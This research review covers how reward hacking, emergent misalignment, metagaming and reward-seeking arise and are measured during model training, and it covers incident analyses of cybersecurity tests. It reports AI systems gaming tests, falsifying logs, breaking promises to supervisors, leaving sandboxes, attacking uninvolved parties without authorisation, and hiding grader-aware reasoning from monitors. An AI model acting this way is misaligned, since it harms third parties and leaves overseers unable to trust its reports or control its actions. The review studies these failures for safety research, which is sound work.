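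The second rise in tampering depended on how much reward the models could earn honestly. When given easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never went back to tampering, although the smaller model did. The researchers also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and hacking took over sooner when the limit was lower. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploiting flaws in the judge never took over on easy problems. It also suggests that developers should be suspicious when a model that rarely earns reward honestly suddenly starts earning more.

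Wu and Tang also looked for an internal sign of hacking. They took pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and extracted the pattern of model activity that separated the two versions. During RL, a hack scored higher on this pattern than a non-hack 97% of the time. The pattern's average strength stayed flat in runs where the models could not change the tests, and closely tracked the hacking rate in runs where they could. The pattern is therefore good for detecting hacks, but it gives little advance warning because it rises at the same time as hacking.

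The larger set of runs that Deng and colleagues recorded also has labels for every step, usually for 256 answers per step. In their environments, a hack earned the same reward as a correct solution, so the reward curve could not show which of the two was becoming more common. Reading early answers could also have misled a developer. In one environment, most of the wrong answers that passed the weak tests at first were ordinary mistakes, while blatant shortcuts were much rarer but eventually took over.

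Changes to the training recipe affected when hacking began. It began earlier when problems were ordered from easy to hard, a common choice, than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the ordering leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest successes compete with the hacks. Hacking also began earlier when more answers were sampled per problem. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that smaller groups of answers made a habit more likely to take off, but they held the total number of attempts fixed, whereas here larger groups meant more attempts in every update. The ordering and sampling results both support the view in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) that hacking depends on the dynamics of training as well as on flaws in the reward.

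EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit for *Investigating reward hacking*. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to transfer hacking from one coding problem to another. But when Deng and colleagues trained Qwen 3 models, hacking came to dominate many of the runs. One possible reason is that each of their environments had a single loophole shared by nearly a thousand problems, so a hack that worked on one problem would work on almost all the others.

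### A reproduction with open models

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reproduces an Anthropic study in which models that learned reward hacking in the company's own training environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. The AISI team followed four open models during RL, two Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and two GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion.

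In one version of the experiment, the prompt described three hacks and told the models not to use them, but all four models learned to hack under most training settings. In another version, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the hacks, then left the hacks out of the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt from the first version, all four learned to hack.

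The document training left most models with a very low but nonzero hacking rate before RL began, while the original models never hacked without a description of the hacks. RL could then amplify this rare hacking, since policy-gradient updates can only reinforce behavior that a model sometimes produces. A test of ordinary size could easily have missed such a low rate. In this version, the team also had to make the models explore more widely, partly by sampling larger groups of answers, before hacking became common.

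In one run, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero, and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly. Golechha and colleagues cannot explain this and think it may only be a defect of the RL process. The collapse is easy to see on a reward chart, but someone who tested a model only during the collapse would have found little hacking and could not have foreseen that the hacking would return.

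A monitor that reads the model's reasoning could have missed the onset in some runs. Two runs of the smaller Olmo model, which differed in the penalty for moving away from the starting model, hacked at similar rates. But the model with the stronger penalty more often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem and then submitted a hack. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with more seeds, so the penalty may not be the cause. Still, counting mentions of hacks in the reasoning is an unreliable way to count hacks.

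### From hacking to other misbehavior

In an earlier run, OpenAI used RL to train a model in the o3-mini family on programming tasks, with a grader that did not detect changes to the unit tests. By the end, the model hacked the tests about 80% of the time. At the same training step, a second copy trained on the same kind of tasks with a stricter grader almost never attempted to hack.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares the two copies on tests unrelated to the original hack. One test measured how often the model confidently answered questions that required tools it did not have. Another gave the model a chance to remove safety oversight while improving something else, such as efficiency. Over the course of RL on programming, both kinds of misbehavior increased in the copy with the weak grader and decreased in the copy with the strict one.

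Both copies scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which looks for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal and unethical acts. The hacking copy also didn't make up substantially more answers about events after its training data ended. Tests that resembled the original cheating revealed more. A finer score on the main test might also have shown a difference, but developers would still have needed the other tests to learn that the model had become more deceptive.

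In the AISI experiment, the spread was severe on some tests and nearly absent on others. The table shows four of the runs in which the model learned to hack. The first two used the same model and recipe with different seeds.

| Run | Aggregate score | Open-ended questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents and prompt | 14.8% | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3% | 71% |
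| Olmo 7B, documents and prompt | 10.1% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 2% | 44% |
| Olmo 32B, documents only | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, documents and prompt | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

The aggregate score hides most of this. In the first run, a single test accounts for about 80% of the total, and in the last run a different test accounts for all of it. The published aggregates match the sum of the four rates divided by six, which suggests that two tests the researchers had dropped still count as zeros. Averaging only the four tests would give about 22% in the first run instead of 14.8%. Someone tracking only the aggregate might see a modest increase while one kind of misbehavior became the model's usual response.

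Hacking also doesn't account for all of the misalignment. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model and the larger GPT-OSS model, training on the documents raised the aggregate score before any RL. The smaller Olmo model drifted slightly toward misalignment even when the researchers disabled the hacks. The larger GPT-OSS model's aggregate score fell when it learned to hack when given both the documents and the prompt.

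For most runs, the experiment cannot show whether misalignment spread suddenly. The researchers recorded hacking throughout RL, but they tested misalignment at every checkpoint in only one run, which used the smaller Olmo model. In the others, they tested a checkpoint from just after hacking peaked. A high misalignment score at that point could reflect either a slow rise that began with the first hacks or a much later jump. The researchers suspect that misalignment spread inconsistently partly because a model can memorize three hacks without learning a general tendency to exploit its grader. If so, a model could hack nearly 100% of the time without much change in its other behavior.

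*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested whether hacking spread to a different set of programming problems. It measured the hacking rate on these problems in the original model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after RL on a separate task. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after RL. For a Qwen model specialized in code, the rate was 4% in the original and 41% after RL. RL increased the rate in every model tested. But the paper did not measure the rate on these problems during RL, so the increase could have been steady or sudden.

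### Sudden changes in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning makes it easier to separate the discovery of bad behavior from its spread. The developers supply the bad behavior in the training examples, so the model does not have to discover it by trial and error. Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior from those examples to unrelated questions, may still come suddenly.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Training took about 40 steps, and they tested about eight checkpoints. To compare the model at each checkpoint with a copy trained on secure code, they had both complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Another model rated the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

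In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two copies stayed near zero through step 8 and then widened sharply. By step 8, the model had seen about a thousand examples and learned 93% of the task. Across all the runs that became misaligned, the last checkpoint without a significant gap had also learned 93% of the task on average. Performance on the training task therefore gave no warning, because it had almost stopped improving before the gap widened.

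Only two of the 12 models trained on code became misaligned with both random seeds, and three others did with only one. All 12 became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice instead, and much earlier, after learning about 39% of the task on average. Truthfulness sometimes declined at the very start of training on code too, in one run by the time the model had learned 6% of the task.

The 0-to-10 ratings give partial credit, so pass-or-fail scoring did not cause the sharp decline. But an average rating barely changes while harmful completions are rare, so the log-odds of a harmful completion might have been rising throughout the flat stretch.

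The task score may also make the two changes look more separate than they are. Suppose the log-odds that a model writes insecure code rise from 3 to 6. The rate goes from 95% to 99.8%, so the model appears to have finished learning the task, although it is still changing. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) compared alignment with training loss, which can keep falling after the task score has leveled off. They varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task, but found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower loss. This suggests that the loss on the bad examples may be more informative than the task score, though it is not the same as pretraining loss.

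Misalignment can also appear once the share of bad training examples passes a threshold. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples were insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. But a finer metric, the strength of an internal "toxic persona" pattern, was already noticeably higher when only 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%.

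The change can reverse just as quickly. The same researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, or 140 examples in total, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

Other researchers have looked for sudden changes inside the model. One method, rank-1 LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a very small addition that can push the model's internal activity in only one direction. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) summarizes work which found that a model trained this way learns the misaligned direction within a narrow window of training steps. Coarse grading cannot explain this result, because a direction is a list of continuous numbers. But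 rank-1 LoRA forces the whole change into one direction, and a model that can adjust all its weights might spread the same change over more of its training.

### The gradient norm as a warning

At each training step, the gradient specifies how to adjust the weights to reduce the loss fastest, and its norm is the size of that adjustment. A peak in the norm means that the loss has become unusually sensitive to the weights. Truong reports that Arnold and Lörch saw a model's behavior change well after this peak. If that order is reliable, developers could treat a peak as an early warning and pause training to test the model before the behavior appears.

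According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch's 2025 study also split the total change in behavior into components. Alignment accounted for only about 3% of the change and declined last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A developer who measured the overall change would have noticed it early, but mostly because the model was writing differently. The developer would have had to measure alignment separately to find out whether the model was also becoming misaligned.

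A peak in the gradient norm can indicate that something is changing quickly, but not whether the change is bad. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The norm spiked each time the data changed, at about steps 700 and 1,400, and the first of these changes was to safe advice. Large training runs mix many kinds of data, so an alarm based on the norm alone would probably go off often.

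Signals tied to particular traits may be more useful. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked how far fine-tuning moved a model along seven internal directions related to alignment. Across 468 checkpoints from four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the method missed 1.8% of the misaligned checkpoints and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the others. That is accurate enough to decide which checkpoints to examine closely, but a harmless run with 100 checkpoints would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The signal persisted in some larger models and longer runs, although the researchers say reliable use may require recalibration.

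In RL, developers would also like to estimate how often a hack occurs while it is still too rare to appear in ordinary samples. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes one attempt. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on known exploits, had it write reasoning that might lead to them, and gave that reasoning to the original model as a starting point. They then corrected for how unlikely the original model was to produce such reasoning by itself. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. Under the policy-gradient equation, the time of onset depends heavily on the starting rate, so a forecast based on such an estimate could put the onset far too late.

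## Tendencies that rose gradually during reinforcement learning

Most of the abrupt onsets above come from small models or from training designed to produce misbehavior. Changes look more gradual in the best checkpoint record from a frontier model, which covers part of the RL that OpenAI used to build o3. This part of training aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research tested its checkpoints for metagaming and reward-seeking.

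### More reasoning about oversight

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI tracked the model's written reasoning during training. The share of answers in which the model recognized an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, even though the training included no alignment environments. It stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability. Metagaming in general, which includes any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario, rose on both kinds of test.

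In Log Falsification, a test where the model can falsify records to avoid a penalty, the share of answers with metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. So longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to mention oversight, does not explain the rise.

The trend also depended on the incentives in the test. In one scenario, the model learns that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. It reasoned about the evaluation more and more as training progressed. In a second version, scoring *below* the threshold blocks deployment, and the researchers saw no such increase.

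Mentions of oversight were hard to count because the model increasingly used ordinary words such as "scoreboard" to refer to it. The researchers had to read many transcripts to notice this. A search for a fixed list of words would have confused changes in vocabulary with changes in metagaming.

The model's actions changed much less than its reasoning. In one test, the model privately answers a survey that will determine what it is allowed to do later, then has to give a copy to a safety board that will refuse any upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. During training, the model reasoned more about oversight and considered more possibilities for what might earn reward. But the rate of misaligned actions started high, fluctuated, and ended about where it began. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments, and OpenAI found no sign of emergent misalignment.

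A developer who tracked only misaligned actions in the survey test would therefore have missed a large change in how the model reasoned. It is less clear whether the model's motives also changed. The researchers say they could not tell from the written reasoning why it took the misaligned actions.

### From late RL to the released model

OpenAI gave the model alignment training before releasing it as o3. On a test that assigns an impossible coding task and checks whether the model falsely reports success, metagaming fell slightly, from 62.1% in late RL to 58.3% in the released model. On the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

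On Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned not to write its metagaming down. The researchers were still working on a way to tell these apart.

The difference matters when the model thinks nobody is checking. A model that reports honestly for the intended reasons should still do so then, but one that reports honestly because it silently expects a grader to look might go back to falsifying.

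Metagaming alone did not stop the model from taking misaligned actions. If the late-RL rates of 54.9% and 95.2% come from the same set of answers, at least 50.1% of those answers contained both metagaming and a misaligned action, because the two rates add up to 150.1%.

Some evidence also suggests that models can reason about graders without writing it down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two examples from Anthropic. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. These findings make it risky to treat a drop in written metagaming as a drop in all metagaming, though neither shows that o3 had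 any unwritten metagaming.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards honesty, a model that values honesty and a model that seeks a high score will both be honest. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could write code just to pass the unit tests, but refrains because it expects a grader to catch it. This model seeks reward without reward hacking, and its code looks the same as that of a model that never considered cheating.

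Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behavior changes. They could have put the new information in the prompt, but the model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. Their method, Contrastive Synthetic Document Finetuning (Contrastive SDF), teaches the belief through training instead:

1. The researchers pick a minor choice that comes up in most programs. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a for-loop or with a shorter form called a list comprehension.
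2. They describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer for-loops.
3. A language model expands this description into about 9,200 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. Half are about the grader and half are about users. They describe only what each party wants and never how AI models behave, since a model could simply imitate that behavior.
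4. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a matching set with the preferences swapped.
5. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

Let R be the share of answers that have a feature f, such as comprehensions. Then

grader gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

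If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points toward the grader's preference. A negative gap would mean that the model followed users' preferences instead. To average over several features, the researchers subtract log-odds instead of percentages, because a feature that already appears in nearly every answer can't rise by many percentage points.

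The researchers added the opposing party after a simpler design failed. In early experiments, they taught models only one party's preference. One of these models had already learned to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it used them. The shift was about the same whichever party the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from it whom the model was trying to please. When two parties want opposite things, the model cannot satisfy both.

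### The trend in o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They used three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the three features, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. They measured the copies' coding style on 14 tests.

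Averaged over the tests, the gap in the grader's favor over each of the other three parties trended upward from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among those three changed much less. RL therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

The rise was large and nearly monotonic on short Python tasks and on a test about broken promises, but weaker on other tests. On programming tasks built around ethical dilemmas, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the gap between grader and users had grown. Averaging over all 14 tests, they estimated an essentially 100% probability that the gap had grown for each pair that included the grader.

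That near-certainty accounts only for chance in sampling answers. All four checkpoints come from a single RL run, and another run of the same recipe might have gone differently. Each rate also comes from a single fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one fine-tuning five times on a smaller model, the final rates stayed within 4 percentage points of each other, but the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%.

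Another possible explanation is that later checkpoints remember the documents better. When asked directly, all the checkpoints recalled the preferences accurately. But on ten of the tests, the share of the answers with the longest reasoning that mentioned the taught preferences rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap still grew. This is only partial evidence against the memory explanation, because on each of those ten tests the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers.

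Højmark and colleagues also ran more direct tests, which put information about the grader in the prompt or the model's working files. In an example from their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks for an odd number, while a stray block of data shows that the grader rewards even ones. Across these tests, the early and late checkpoints did what the grader rewarded at nearly the same rate, between 39% and 42% of the time. A developer who relied on these tests alone would have concluded that reward-seeking had hardly changed during RL.

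### Promises to a supervisor

Preferences about for-loops are harmless, so the researchers also applied the method to honesty. In the broken-promises test, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming task. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of the model learned from documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

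| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale. In Log Falsification, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

A developer who tested only the copies that expected the grader to reward honesty would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9%. RL would have seemed to be making the model more honest, even though the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward. A motive can therefore drift while the behavior that developers measure stays flat, as in the survey test, or improves.

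The sizes of these gaps are less certain than the direction of the change, because the documents had side effects that differed between the checkpoints. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its rate before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made both copies more honest. At the late checkpoint, the 87% rate was close to the rate before fine-tuning. Still, a general push toward honesty would not by itself create a 78-point gap between two copies of the same model.

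These checkpoints also came before safety training, so the results do not establish why misaligned actions later fell sharply in Log Falsification. Running Contrastive SDF on the released model could help explain the drop. If the model's honesty still depended on what the grader rewarded, that would be evidence against the more reassuring interpretation.

### Checks on models with known tendencies

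To test whether the grader gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. It did less well on three other tests, where the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. But the original model had already leaned toward the grader, and the training moved it toward users on every test. The method may therefore be better at detecting a change in a model than at showing which party it favors overall.

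They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with RL until they learned to cheat by editing unit tests. In gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the reward hacker. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and more openly, which fits its larger increase.

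The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the hackers had learned something broader than a single trick. However, they were compared with the original models, not with models given the same amount of RL under a grader that could not be fooled. Some of the increase might therefore come from the additional RL on code rather than from the hacking.

### An attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

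In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 as a course project and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 suits this test because Ai2 released the whole training process along with the finished models, as *Olmo 3* describes. Outside researchers can therefore compare checkpoints from before and after RL, which they cannot do for o3.

The results may differ because RL did not make Olmo 3 a reward-seeker. The o3 result comes from one run of one company's model, and Olmo 3 may have received less RL or trained on a narrower range of tasks. Højmark and colleagues point out that reward-seeking is a general strategy that scores well across many environments, so the range of tasks could matter.

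The measurement may also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the setup was poor. Kimi K2.5, for example, had definitely learned to hack, yet its gap reached only 15 points with documents written for OpenAI's models.

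A lack of awareness of being tested is a less convincing explanation. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) measured how often, on five safety benchmarks, the model wrote that it was being evaluated. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose substantially in supervised fine-tuning, collapsed during preference training, and rose again in RL. It was roughly twice as high in a 32-billion-parameter version with about three more weeks of RL as in an otherwise identical version. RL thus made Olmo 3 more likely to write about being tested, whether or not it made the model care more about its grader. The two reversals also show that a trend in one stage of training can be a poor predictor of the next.

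### A slope or a step

Four checkpoints leave three long stretches of training in which nobody measured reward-seeking. In the earlier example of tampering that takes over suddenly, testing at 0, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 units of training would give rates of about 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 99%. The average grader gap in o3 rose more evenly than those rates, which is mild evidence against a single late jump.

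However, the average could rise steadily even if the gap jumped in every individual test. Suppose the log-odds gap goes from 0 to 1.4 in a single step in each of the 14 tests. If five tests jump between the first two checkpoints, five more before the third, and the last four before the fourth, the average gap at the four checkpoints will be 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.4. The nearly monotonic rise on two individual tests makes this less likely for those tests, but each of their results is an average over three features.

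The timing is even less clear from the promise-breaking results, which compare only two checkpoints. The gap could have grown from 16 to 78 points gradually or within a few dozen updates.

More checkpoints would narrow this down. Repeating the whole coding-style experiment takes 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint, but the promise test takes only two. Running the promise test at ten evenly spaced checkpoints between the early and late ones would take 20 copies and show whether most of the increase happened in just one of the eleven resulting intervals.

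## How dispositions changed between releases and settings

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It began restoring the old version three days after completing the rollout.

### An update that passed its tests

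OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had changed several things at once. It tried to help the model better use user feedback, memory and fresher data, and it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

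Changes that look harmless separately can add up to a large effect. Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of conversations, which is about −3 in log-odds, and each of three changes adds 1.2. Any one change would raise the rate to 14%, but all three would raise it to 65%.

Before the launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, including tests of behavior. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had reacted well. People who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly, so sycophancy can raise a model's ratings in a user trial.

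OpenAI finished rolling out the ChatGPT update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was even supporting users' delusions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started the rollback on Monday.

Users saw flattery jump between two versions of the same model. It may have risen gradually during the RL that produced the new version, but OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test that could have caught the rise. Larger tuned models tend to abandon correct answers less often, but that trend could not have predicted this change, which came from a new round of post-training.

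Later in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's models. Models of similar ability differed in how much they flattered users (sycophancy) and how much they secretly pursued goals their developers did not intend (scheming). Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model except o3. OpenAI found that turning on a model's reasoning did not always reduce scheming, although reasoning usually raises benchmark scores.

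### Biased reasoning across Claude releases

In 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the behavior to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing.

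Claude Mythos 5, for example, kept reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. During the incident, it clearly recognized only about 1% of the evidence as coming from real systems. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

Anthropic then tested 11 released models on 12 simulated scenarios, five times each, and had a grader score their reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (most biased). Models from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. The average was about 2.4 for Mythos Preview, 4.0 for Mythos 5, 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. The newest models are clearly better, but extending the trend from Mythos Preview would have given the wrong prediction for Mythos 5. Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning closely while it trained these models,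 so it considers the decline in bias a side effect of other training changes.

Anthropic could not find a single cause for the setback with Mythos 5, but one training decision probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. The first was trained in environments that taught it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting failure when it had no legitimate way to finish a task. The second was trained without these environments and was also penalized for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

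The company now considers it a mistake to have left out those environments. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's RL and trained a copy with more of those environments. The copy's average biased-reasoning score fell from about 5.2 to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both models had the same pretraining and the same RL up to that checkpoint, so the pretraining loss could not have predicted the difference.

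Anthropic's pre-release audit had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. So the audit could not show how the model would behave in the kind of situation that led to the incident.

A single reassuring incident can also mislead. An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of runs.

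### Fewer attacks and more suspicion of tests

UK AISI had a similar incident in July 2026. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs a model took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often eight models, given 100 simulated challenges, took an attack on an uninvolved party to its final stage. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. By contrast, the rate rose across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

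Rising capability may explain part of OpenAI's increase. When GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, not the harm the attack would do. Its 0% rate may therefore reflect a lack of ability, in which case a more capable successor with the same inclination would attack more often. GPT-6 Astra's rate is harder to interpret because in 89% of runs the model correctly reasoned that the results it received were fabricated.

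Anthropic's decrease is also ambiguous. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Models that suspect such a test generally do not attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the decrease came from better alignment. The same question arose about o3's improvement between late RL and release.

By a rough calculation, test awareness alone could explain the whole decrease if Opus 5 recognized about 98% of the runs as tests. This assumes that it would still attack in 60% of the runs it did not recognize and in none of the others, giving an overall rate of 1%. Awareness that high is possible, since models do not write down everything they notice, but less would be needed if alignment had also improved.

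Test awareness has not followed a steady trend either. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognizing tests, and that Mythos Preview appeared more aware than Opus 4.6. The 2% for Mythos 5 is low by comparison, but it comes from a different test.

The table compares four Claude models on AISI's test and three Anthropic tests. Anthropic measured biased reasoning, how often models took a severely harmful action in a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution, and how often they tried to leave a sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) during coding tasks.

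| Model | Biased reasoning (1–10) | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave sandbox | Completed attack in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 4.6 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 4.0 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

All four measures improved from Mythos 5 to Opus 5, which suggests that they have something in common. But from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, biased reasoning fell slightly while the other three rose sharply. From Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1, sandbox escapes disappeared while severely harmful actions stayed about the same. Every released model, including Mythos 5, scored 0% on a simplified version of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so a developer who relied on that test would have seen no change.

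Anthropic's automated auditor tries to provoke misbehavior, which probably inflates the absolute rates. In AISI's test, Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% rate may be too low.

### The same weights in a different setting

A model's behavior can also change a lot without any new training. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the AISI incident in a simulation and inserted up to 16 statements into Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, indicating that its target was a real, uninvolved person. After about four statements, the model would usually say, if asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. An evaluation that only asked the model for its judgment would have made it look much safer than it was, and the 2022 curves for self-preservation share this weakness.

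How recently the model had received an instruction also affected its behavior. Anthropic replayed moments from the Mythos 5 incident shortly before the model took harmful actions, and inserted a reminder of what the task allowed. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last, and 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

The largest study of such effects, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), examined cheating among AI agents that work together. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and fixed the designs and predictions in advance. The agents received programming tasks with one wrong test, which a correct program would fail. Vaid told them not to write code just to pass that test, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task.

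When agents based on the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw only honest work in the record, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheating had been accepted.

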